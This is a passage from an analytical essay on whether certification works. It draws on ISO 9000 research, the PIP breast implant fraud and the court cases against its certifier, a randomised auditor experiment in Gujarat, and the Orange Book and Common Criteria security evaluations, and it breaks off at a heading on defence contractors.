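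The same managers rated both the use of the standard and most of its benefits, which weakens the evidence because a manager who likes ISO 9000 may give high marks for everything. The company accounts partly protect against this, and the link between learning and daily use held up better in the accounts than the curve did. But as Naveh and colleagues acknowledge, successful companies may also have more time and money to improve their procedures.

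### What the documents are good for

Defenders of the standard reply that critics underrate paperwork. *The case for ISO 9000* reports a survey of more than 100 quality managers and representatives at certified British manufacturing and service firms. Earlier surveys had often asked managers with little or no daily experience of the standard. Most of the quality professionals were content with its contribution to quality improvement and thought many past criticisms were inappropriate. Their opinion deserves some weight because they know better than most people what happens to a corrective-action form. But running the system is also their job, and other workers, such as furnace operators, might have rated it less favorably.

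In Quality Digest's *The Reality of ISO 9000*, Tad Chapman of Analytical Solutions, a company with eight employees, says that complying with the standard forced the firm to understand its whole process better. The firm also ended up with less paper because it streamlined its procedures along the way. The quality director of AlliedSignal Aerospace, which had registered 60% of its facilities, valued the standard as a way to clear out and update the company's existing quality system. These are two satisfied users in a trade magazine, so their accounts show only that such benefits are possible.

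The broken bolts example shows other uses. The first factory could trace its batches, so it warned the customers for two other batches and did not have to recall a month's production. The engineer used the furnace times to find the cause. A new operator could learn the four-hour rule from the written instruction, even if the colleague who knew it best had left.

Some of these benefits do not require anyone to consult the documents every day. A furnace log that nobody reads for a year can still be very valuable after a failure, as long as the operator wrote down the real times when the bolts went in. The difference between useful records and paper compliance therefore depends on whether the records are true, as well as on how often people use them. The form at the second factory is worse than no form, because the quality manager will now consider the matter closed.

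### Customers who check

Whether a certified firm behaves like the first factory or the second depends partly on why it wanted the certificate. *ISO 9000* (Boiral and Roy, 2007) extended the earlier classification to four groups based on firms' motives (quality enthusiasts, ISO integrators, ritual integrators and dissidents) and compared the groups' problems and benefits. We might expect firms that certified under pressure from customers to be ritual integrators, since they wanted to satisfy somebody else.

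In the North American survey, managers who reported stronger demands for quality from customers and regulators also reported greater operational improvements from the standard. The correlation between these demands and daily use of the standard was only 0.10. Naveh and colleagues note that the results conflict with the theory that outside pressure produces superficial adoption. But they asked managers about demands for quality, and a customer can demand a certificate while caring very little about quality.

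*Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) found that how closely certified firms in China followed the standard depended on what their customers wanted, whether the customers monitored them, and what penalties the firms expected from those customers. A bolt maker would therefore be more likely to keep to its baking times if its main customer cared about cracking, sent engineers to inspect the furnace, and would move the order elsewhere after a bad batch. If the customer asked only for a copy of the certificate, the bolt maker would have less reason to do more than pass the audit.

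These are associations, and some could arise because demanding customers choose better suppliers to begin with. Still, firms under outside pressure are more likely to comply only on paper when outsiders check only the paperwork, and this explanation reconciles Meyer and Rowan's theory with the North American result.

If firms use the standard more seriously when customers monitor them, a certificate will be most reliable for buyers who also check suppliers themselves, as the British Ministry of Defence did when it kept the right to enter its suppliers' premises. That is a problem for third-party certification, which was supposed to spare customers from visiting their suppliers. Smaller buyers may benefit from a large customer's visits if the supplier fills their orders using the same equipment and procedures. They cannot count on this, because the supplier may take special care only with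 the large customer's orders, and the certificate won't show whether it does.

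## Certifiers paid by the firms they check: breast implants in Europe and an experiment in Gujarat

Patients can check even less than a small buyer of bolts can. A woman who receives a breast implant cannot visit the factory or test what is inside the implant. European law therefore required manufacturers to pass an outside assessment before selling such products. Member states designated the assessors, called notified bodies, but each manufacturer chose and paid its own. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier separate from TÜV NORD.

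### Seven years with the wrong gel

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to France's highest civil court (Cour de cassation, 2023). In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into Class III, the category for the riskiest devices, so the certifier also had to examine their design. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued the certificate 19 days later.

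The file specified a silicone gel from NuSil, an American supplier. By then PIP had been using an unapproved industrial gel for well over a year. Criminal investigators dated the start of the fraud to October 2002, the month TÜV Rheinland first renewed its approval of the quality system.

TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), usually known as *Schmitt*. During that time it never ordered an inspection of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports 13 checks between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the regulations.

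The French medicines agency inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained a different gel from the one in the certified file. The gel could cause inflammation and the implants could rupture early, so the health ministry advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation two weeks after the inspection. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that about 30,000 French women were affected and that more than 18,000 of them had had their implants removed by 2018. Tens of thousands of women in other countries also had PIP implants.

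### Twenty thousand implants and no gel

Auditors from TÜV Rheinland and its French subsidiary told the criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. They had checked PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. (The German courts worked from a different version of the facts, in which TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records. This may partly explain why they treated the company more leniently than the French courts eventually did.)

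PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the purchasing database but did not invent purchases of the approved NuSil gel to replace them, so the remaining records of approved gel were accurate. Those purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, even though it made about 20,000 of the implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together.

TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was harder than it looks. PIP bought many raw materials, including other NuSil products, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much of it the year's production needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. This is a fair objection to expecting auditors to reconcile every material at every visit, but it is much less convincing for the main ingredient of a Class III implant in a year when PIP bought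 none of it and output was about three times its recent average. PIP might have had an innocent explanation, such as a large stockpile, but an auditor who noticed the figures would have had to ask for it. The Cour de cassation also accepted that simply asking NuSil how much it had delivered would have confirmed the problem.

A surprise visit would probably also have exposed the scheme, because PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they heard that an audit was coming. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) concluded that unannounced checks would necessarily have done so. "Necessarily" may be too strong, since no such check took place, but a factory that needed advance notice to hide its main raw material was very vulnerable to one.

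The auditors had other reasons for concern. In a second judgment on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) referred to significant and recurring departures from the approved quality system in sterilisation, the handling of complaints and the monitoring of incidents with implants already in use. The auditors had recorded these problems themselves. But the French subsidiary's auditors played down their importance and recommended that PIP keep its certification, and the subsidiary grew closer to PIP. The newspaper's count of 13 clean checks is therefore too generous to PIP.

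### What the courts required of the certifier

Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, went to prison, but the victims needed someone who could pay them. PIP was bankrupt, and its insurance was capped at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal study. Many victims therefore sued TÜV Rheinland.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive on medical devices required. The EU court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. The directive allowed it to do these things when it judged them necessary. But if there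 was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all necessary steps to find out whether the certificate should stand.

The court also held that notified bodies are involved to protect the people who use the devices. A German appeal court had taken the opposite view, reasoning that certification served only to meet the conditions for selling a product. But under the EU court's ruling, national law determines when a negligent notified body must compensate patients.

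Before this ruling, every German court that had dealt with PIP cases had found TÜV Rheinland not liable, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in a separate case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages. The French courts changed their position more than once.

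| Date | French court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Quashed the 2015 decision and ordered a new appeal in Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in another case | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Upheld the finding of fault and sent the question of damages to Lyon |

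Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women were told to repay damages after the 2015 reversal. The Paris decision of 2021 covered some 2,700 women, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021).

By 2023 the main dispute was over when the certifier's liability began. The Aix court had held it responsible for implants sold from April 2001, but the fraud did not begin until late 2002, and the first audit that should have caught it took place in November 2004. The Paris court had set the starting date at September 2006, although the purchasing records already showed no purchases of approved gel in 2004. The Cour de cassation rejected both dates as inconsistent with the courts' own findings. Together, its two judgments suggest a starting date of late 2004, which would leave women who received their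 implants in 2003 with a much weaker claim against the certifier.

The payments so far have been modest. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, describe two further decisions, in January and June 2024, in which the Cour de cassation again accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced or specially prompted inspections. The company could appeal against whatever the Lyon court decided, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

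The threat of damages gives a certifier a reason to be careful, and the French rulings have made that threat more credible. But the incentive is slow and uncertain. After auditors looked at PIP's purchases in November 2004, it took almost nineteen years for the highest court to settle whether their employers had been at fault.

### Surprise visits become compulsory

The EU started to change its rules before the courts had finished. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies audit every manufacturer without warning at least once every three years. The recommendation was not binding, and the *Schmitt* judgment later found no general duty to make such visits. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* described the judgment as raising more questions than answers.

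The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021, settled the question for new certificates. As adopted, it requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The notified body must keep the audit schedule secret from the manufacturer and, during the visit, test a sample of the finished devices or of the work in progress. For Class III devices, the auditors must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of devices made, which is close to the check that would have exposed PIP.

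The regulation also generally bars a lead auditor from auditing the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, to prevent auditors from becoming too close to their clients. Experts from the Commission and other member states now help assess notified bodies, which were previously assessed only by their own national authorities.

One surprise visit every five years would very probably have caught a fraud that lasted more than seven, but it is weaker protection against a shorter one. If a manufacturer used the wrong material for one year, a visit at a random time in a five-year period would have about a one-in-five chance of falling within that year. The regulation relies on the other checks to catch frauds that the visits miss.

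The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body, so the reform changed what auditors must do but left them a possible reason to go easy on a client. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems. A field experiment in western India provides the best evidence on how much it matters that the client chooses and pays the auditor.

### Paying for a clean report in Gujarat

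Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The scheme had good safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. These rules are comparable to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers, and stricter in some respects.

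But hardly anyone trusted the reports. The regulator thought them too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors must have been skipping measurements and making up the results.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left 240 under the old one. For the first group, they made four changes:

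- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent technical colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

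Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also back-checked some of the plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements from the same plants soon afterwards.

### Readings just below the limit

The limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An auditor who wants to help a client without attracting attention will report a figure just below it. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% above it. The back-checkers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

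A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker will often get different results. But this variation would not explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just inside the limit. The back-checks did not show the same cluster, as they would have if plants had been carefully keeping their emissions barely legal.

The pattern held for other pollutants. The table gives results for particles and for all pollutants together. The figures in the last two rows are approximate, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

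| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Particles just below the limit, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Particles just below the limit, new system | 39% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, old system | 85% | 56% |
| All pollutants within the limit, new system | 67% | 62% |

Under the old system, auditors overstated compliance by about 29 percentage points. Under the new one, they overstated it by about 5 points, roughly 80% less. Far too many particle readings were still just below the limit, so false reporting had not disappeared.

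To test whether the new system had attracted more honest auditors, Duflo and colleagues looked at the audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when working under the new rules. These auditors already knew how to measure pollution accurately, and they did so much more often when a false report no longer helped them win business.

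### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Because pollutants are measured in different units, they expressed the results in standard deviations. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and plants whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191.

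Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could also be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards.

This makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Better auditing did very little to reduce pollution unless the regulator was prepared to act on the auditors' findings.

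The size of the average fall is somewhat uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme values reduced the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers thought the high readings were genuine, since the same plants had long records of violations.

### A package that cannot be taken apart

Duflo and colleagues tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, and added the accuracy bonus for everyone in the second year. We therefore cannot tell from the experiment how much each part contributed, or whether a cheaper version would have worked. In particular, the experiment does not show that stopping firms from paying their auditors would be enough.

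The parts probably depended on one another. If auditors had been paid more without back-checks, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. If plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business, even with some back-checks. If auditors had been assigned to plants at the old price, the fee would not have covered the measurements.

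Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors had also started to report more accurately at old-system plants if one of their clients had recently been back-checked. These results suggest that checking auditors' accuracy and paying for it had effects of their own. But the researchers did not randomise either comparison, so something else could have changed at the same time.

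The auditors' visits were announced in advance under both systems, and only the back-checks were a surprise. The experiment is therefore good evidence for surprise checks on auditors' work, but it did not directly test surprise audits like those the EU now requires.

The new system seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate extra costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300. But the experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the people who checked them.

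### Who pays and who audits in supply chains

Gujarat could be an unusually bad case. Its auditors were mostly small firms competing on price, and the regulator rarely looked at their reports. A large international certifier has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in markets with a few large firms may have better incentives, but add that this has not been enough to keep reporting reliable in the United States.

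Evidence from global supply chains suggests that who pays the auditor matters there too. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) summarise their 2016 study of nearly 17,000 audits of whether suppliers followed codes of conduct. The audits took place in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006, according to Human Rights Watch. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

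Some of the differences could have other causes, because this was not an experiment. A supplier that volunteers to pay for an audit may have fewer problems than one whose customer sends in the auditors, and a factory may have fixed its problems by the time the same team returns. The finding on payment is easier to believe because it agrees with the Gujarat experiment, where random assignment ruled out such explanations. Human Rights Watch also spoke to auditors who had been asked to delete findings, or to leave the more serious ones out of the report and pass them on orally or in separate emails.

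The results on experience and repeat visits point to a trade-off in designing audit schemes. An auditor who knows a factory well should be better at noticing what has changed, but may also become friendly with its managers, as the French court thought had happened at PIP. Rotating auditors frequently reduces that risk but loses some of their knowledge of the factory. Better training avoids this trade-off, so it may be the easier improvement to make.

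### Is it an auditor's job to catch fraud?

TÜV Rheinland argues that it did the job the law gave it, which was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, and that PIP systematically hid any sign of other raw materials from the auditors. Pogust Goodhead's *Breast Implant Victims Receive Positive Judgment After 10-Year Battle* quotes a statement in which the company maintained that "it was not its role to track down the fraud". The French criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as one of PIP's victims.

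This position has much to support it. Most nonconformities come from carelessness, and announcing an audit is a sensible way to find them because the right people and records will be available. If auditors treated every client as a suspect, audits would cost more and honest managers might become less willing to discuss their problems. A determined fraudster can also adapt. If PIP had expected auditors to compare its purchases with its production, it could have forged some NuSil invoices as well.

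There was no obvious warning from patients either. TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the reported rupture rate for PIP's silicone implants was about 0.04% between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers, and rose only at the end of 2009. Pogust Goodhead, a law firm, says, citing the British health service, that PIP implants were almost six times as likely to rupture as others. Both could be true if doctors reported only a small fraction of ruptures. An outside check of the factory was needed because PIP had been selling the implants for years by the time reliable evidence of failures reached the authorities.

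The defence is much weaker for this fraud than for fraud in general. The auditors could have caught PIP without seeing through a forged document. Records that they told investigators they routinely checked showed that a company making 20,000 implants had bought no approved gel. The auditors had also found repeated problems with sterilisation and complaints, which under the *Schmitt* ruling gave them a duty to look harder.

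The defence is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the certificate. People who relied on the mark could not see which gel had been used, just as they could not see whether a bolt had been baked. An audit that assumes the manufacturer is honest about such hidden properties offers customers the least protection where they need it most.

The Gujarat results do not show whether PIP would have been caught if someone else had chosen and paid its auditors, because the auditors in Gujarat wrote down false readings, whereas no court found that TÜV Rheinland's auditors knew about the gel. Auditors with no client to keep might have taken the recurring problems more seriously and asked for a surprise visit. But if they had kept to announced visits and never compared PIP's purchases with its output, PIP could have deceived them just as easily. In Gujarat, surprise audits alone would probably have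 achieved little, because an auditor willing to invent a reading can do so after any visit.

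## Defence security certification: the Orange Book, Common Criteria and CMMC

Military rules also grew into an international standard for computer security, the Common Criteria. Its evaluators examine a product, such as an operating system, rather than the company that makes it. It is therefore a closer parallel to testing an AI model than ISO 9001 is, and its record gives some idea of whether certification works better when evaluators examine the product.

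### Grading computers for secret files

By the late 1960s the American armed forces wanted many people to share one computer, including people without clearance for some of the files on it. A Pentagon task force under Willis Ware reported in 1970 that the technology of the day could not keep those files safe. For most of the following decade, the government paid contractors to develop special secure systems. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) recounts how it then decided to grade commercial products instead. Lipner reviewed the Orange Book criteria before they were published and later led a secure-development programme at Microsoft, so he had first-hand knowledge of the system but was not a neutral observer.

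The Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, commonly called the Orange Book, in August 1983. A catalogue entry from the US standards agency, NIST (1985), dates the final version to December 1985. The Orange Book's classes ran from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1.

The biggest change came between C2 and B1. At C2, users decided who could read their files, and the system recorded what they did. At B1, the system labelled files by classification and enforced the labels. It stopped an officer from copying a Top Secret file into one that a colleague with a lower clearance could read, whether the officer tried to do so by accident or a malicious program tried under the officer's account. At A1, the vendor also had to verify the design mathematically.

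Government staff did the evaluations, with help from government-funded research centres. This was close to second-party assessment, because the government was also the customer the criteria were meant to protect.

Vendors thought they knew what to expect, because a 1982 draft of the Orange Book had named example products for each class. The final version left the examples out. IBM's security product RACF had been an example for C2, but in 1984 it received only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought doing so would slow the system down too much, but a competing product did it and received C2. The evaluators had a good case, since the requirement was in the text.

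Evaluators also made demands that were not in the Orange Book. In an online forum in 1988, one participant defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". The Orange Book required little documentation at C2 and B1, but evaluators insisted on detailed design documents because they could not otherwise understand the products. Vendors hired people to write the documents, which according to Lipner satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers. The scheme therefore led to paper compliance even though it examined products.

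### Few buyers for the safest computers

The evaluators expected vendors to start at C2 and move up quickly. Lipner's yearly figures for 1984 to 1998 add up as follows.

| Class | Completed evaluations |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 (highest) | 4 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and several of those were for new versions of the same product. Few customers wanted such systems, even within government. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. The strict labels were also awkward to use. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them in a military e-mail system, they made it almost unusable.

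The government then promoted the lower class under the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 products. The number of evaluations rose to 17 in 1994, and it became hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been evaluated. The policy succeeded partly because vendors were already willing to sell what it required.

It is unclear how much this improved security. C2-style access controls are now common, but Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. A panellist at a 2004 National Academies workshop said of C2 ratings that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't." Overall, Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, mainly because it diverted researchers and vendors to features and documents that customers did not use.

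### Claims, profiles and levels

The American scheme was open only to American vendors, so other countries set up their own. Many of them adopted the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), and a vendor that wanted to sell in both the United States and Europe needed two evaluations. Governments began discussing a joint scheme in the early 1990s. By the end of the decade, the Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, had replaced both schemes.

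The Common Criteria separate what a product should do from how thoroughly somebody has checked it. A protection profile sets out security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, and usually comes from a government agency or a group of users. In a security target, the vendor describes its own product and makes specific claims about it. In the bolt example, the protection profile would be the customer's drawing and the security target the bolt maker's.

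A vendor must write a security target but does not have to base it on a protection profile. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, observed that profiles had not caught on as their supporters had probably expected. A product could therefore earn a certificate for meeting claims its own vendor had chosen.

The check can be done at seven levels of thoroughness, called evaluation assurance levels. This table gives shortened descriptions of four of them, taken from *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

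| Level | What the evaluation involves |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent tests against a specification, where the threats are not serious |
| 4 | A review of methods and design, testing, and an independent search for obvious vulnerabilities |
| 6 | A search to ensure that the product resists highly capable attackers |
| 7 | A formal design, and independent confirmation of all the vendor's test results |

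The vendor chooses an accredited commercial laboratory, negotiates a price and pays it. Government staff, called validators, then review the laboratory's results and issue the certificate. In the United States, a partnership between NIST and the National Security Agency (NSA) ran this system.

Member countries accept one another's certificates up to level 4, which saves vendors from repeating the work. A buyer might therefore depend on a foreign laboratory that a foreign vendor had paid and a foreign government had supervised. In February 2006 there were 22 members and 247 evaluated products. A product's place on the official list meant that it had met its vendor's security claims. The American committee that set policy for national security systems warned that a listing did not by itself mean that the product was secure.

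### Windows 2000 and the well-behaved office

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had earned a Common Criteria level 4 certificate (Redmond Channel Partner, *Windows and Common Criteria*, 2003). The certificate covered three editions, each with Service Pack 3 and one specific fix (Microsoft, *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*).

The requirements came from the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), which replaced class C2. The NSA intended the profile for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". It was not meant to resist determined and well-funded attackers. The profile also assumed that administrators were neither careless nor hostile, and that all other systems the computer communicated with were under the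 same management.

These assumptions did not fit an ordinary office computer in 2002, which exchanged e-mail with strangers and downloaded files from the internet. They made more sense for the Orange Book, because its classes were designed for standalone computers, according to *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, who contributed to the Orange Book. The Windows evaluation used updated requirements but still addressed a much milder threat than most customers faced.

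Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, advises customers in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* to keep the computer off the internet, avoid e-mail and install software only from developers they trust completely. A higher assurance level would not help, because it would only give customers more confidence that Windows met the same weak requirements. The profile called for level 3, so Microsoft had already gone one level further than required.

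Shapiro was developing a rival operating system and overstated part of the case. He compared a level 4 evaluation to an accounting audit that never checks the numbers, but GAO's description of level 4 includes testing and an independent search for vulnerabilities. He also conceded that the profile Windows had met was the most complete standard one for operating systems at the time, and that commercial Unix systems were no better. The "level 4" label could still easily have misled customers who had not read the profile to see what the certificate covered.

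The certificate was also tied to particular settings. Microsoft published a guide to them but warned customers that the settings were meant to achieve certification and needed thorough testing before use. A customer that chose different settings, or installed a later service pack to close a security hole, was no longer running the system the laboratory had examined. Keeping the certified version could therefore be less safe than updating it. Vendors could ask for an evaluation of only the changes in a new version, but the official list of evaluated products still lagged. Ten of 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that products on the list were not the most current versions.

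### Flaws fixed but not counted

From July 2002, federal policy required agencies to buy evaluated security products for national security systems. GAO examined the American scheme between May 2005 and February 2006, interviewing vendors, laboratories and officials and surveying 24 agencies.

The people who ran the scheme said that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, leading to an average of two or three fixes per product. If that is right, the 127 products on the American list had about 250 to 380 fixes in total. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited also said that evaluation had improved how they developed software. The reported fixes are better evidence of improved products than most research on ISO 9001 offers, because each fix changed something that customers used.

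However, the averages came from officials with an interest in the scheme and did not separate serious flaws from trivial ones. Some vendors would also have found the same flaws themselves. A vendor could remove a flawed feature from the scope of the evaluation instead of fixing it, and presumably still sell it as part of the product.

GAO could not check the officials' figures because the scheme had not collected data on flaws and fixes. The laboratories had this information but had signed non-disclosure agreements with the vendors. GAO suggested publishing summary figures that would not reveal any company's secrets. The Department of Defense agreed and said that work on ways to measure the scheme's effectiveness had already started. A count of fixes would have been useful, but it would not have shown whether attackers broke into evaluated products less often than similar uncertified products.

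The scheme was also short of qualified people. It had 142 products in evaluation, up from about 20 in 2002, and another five to seven arrived each month. In the 2005 fiscal year it lost about ten validators, and each replacement needed one to two years of training. Vendors needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin. Products could therefore be out of date by the time they were certified.

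### A paperclip and a pair of keys

*How Certification Systems Fail*, by the Cambridge security researchers Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), criticises the move from government evaluators to laboratories that vendors choose and pay. These laboratories have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. Government validators are supposed to prevent such leniency, and a poor laboratory can lose its licence. But Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost one, and laboratories with high standards complained to them that those standards had lost them business.

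Their main examples come from banking. The Ingenico i3300 was a shop terminal where customers typed their card PINs. Its protection profile required it to detect or defeat any bugging device a criminal added. The researchers found that a criminal could cut a small hole in the case, hook a paperclip onto a wire carrying unencrypted PINs, and hide the recording equipment in a compartment at the back. Criminals were already using similar attacks.

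The vendor advertised the terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had reviewed the work or issued a certificate. The British banks' trade body approved such terminals as "evaluated" rather than "certified", a distinction few shoppers would have understood. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had done the work, and they were refused a copy of the report. The case shows how easily a vendor could benefit from the Common Criteria name without government review. It does not show that the full process would have missed the flaw, because the terminal went through only an imitation of that process.

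The second example, the IBM 4758, had a genuine certificate. Banks used the device to store cryptographic keys, and it held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a related US standard for cryptographic equipment. Layers of mesh, epoxy resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors protected it from anyone who tried to open it. But the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that enforced the banks' rules about who could obtain which keys.

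The device protected valuable keys with triple-DES encryption, using 112-bit keys made of two 56-bit halves. It would export a 112-bit key only after encrypting it under another 112-bit key. To work with older equipment, it could also generate single 56-bit keys, which are short enough for an attacker to find by trying every possibility.

An attacker could request two of these short keys from the device and work out both, which took two days in 2001. The software did not check which halves belonged together, so the attacker could join the two into a new 112-bit key, have the device export its secrets encrypted under that key, and decrypt them all. Finding a 112-bit key directly would mean searching 2¹¹² possibilities, but this method needed only two searches of 2⁵⁶, about 36 quadrillion times less work. The attack required no physical tampering.

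The researchers or their colleagues had broken both products themselves, so these two cases don't show how often certified products fail. They do illustrate the Ware report's distinction between certifying a product's design and certifying each installation of it. Ware wanted evaluators to do both, to include the operators' procedures when certifying an installation, and to recertify it later. The Orange Book, FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria cover only the design. A bank's customers depend on the whole installation, and Murdoch and colleagues report that banks cited certification against customers who disputed withdrawals, often without disclosing the reports behind it.

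### From reading designs to running tests

In the late 1990s, independent researchers began to publish security holes in commercial products. Lipner writes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". He gives no failure rates, and the comparison may be unfair to certified products, because popular software attracts more attackers and is probably more likely to be certified. But the people running national schemes were worried enough to start questioning the process as early as 2005.

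Certification schemes eventually concluded that detailed examinations, with their extensive design documents, produced no benefit. They moved to narrow profiles that list particular security features and specify the tests for each one. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features from then on. The scheme had little reason to disparage its own past work, so this admission deserves considerable weight, even without published figures on break-ins.

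Specified tests have advantages. Two laboratories that run the same test should get the same result, so a vendor gains less by looking for a lenient laboratory. Vendors also spend less time writing documents that their developers will never read, and buyers can compare products on the same tests.

In return, the American scheme gave up trying to judge an operating system as a whole. A test can confirm that a computer locks an account after five wrong passwords, but it will not find a flaw in another component that lets an intruder in without a password. A fixed list of tests would probably also have missed the attack on the IBM 4758, because the device carried out each command as designed and the weakness came from combining them. A skilled evaluator who studied the design might have noticed it. But many evaluators under the old system spent their time on documents and missed such weaknesses,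 so the schemes may have given up less than these examples suggest.

### Defence contractors that marked their own work

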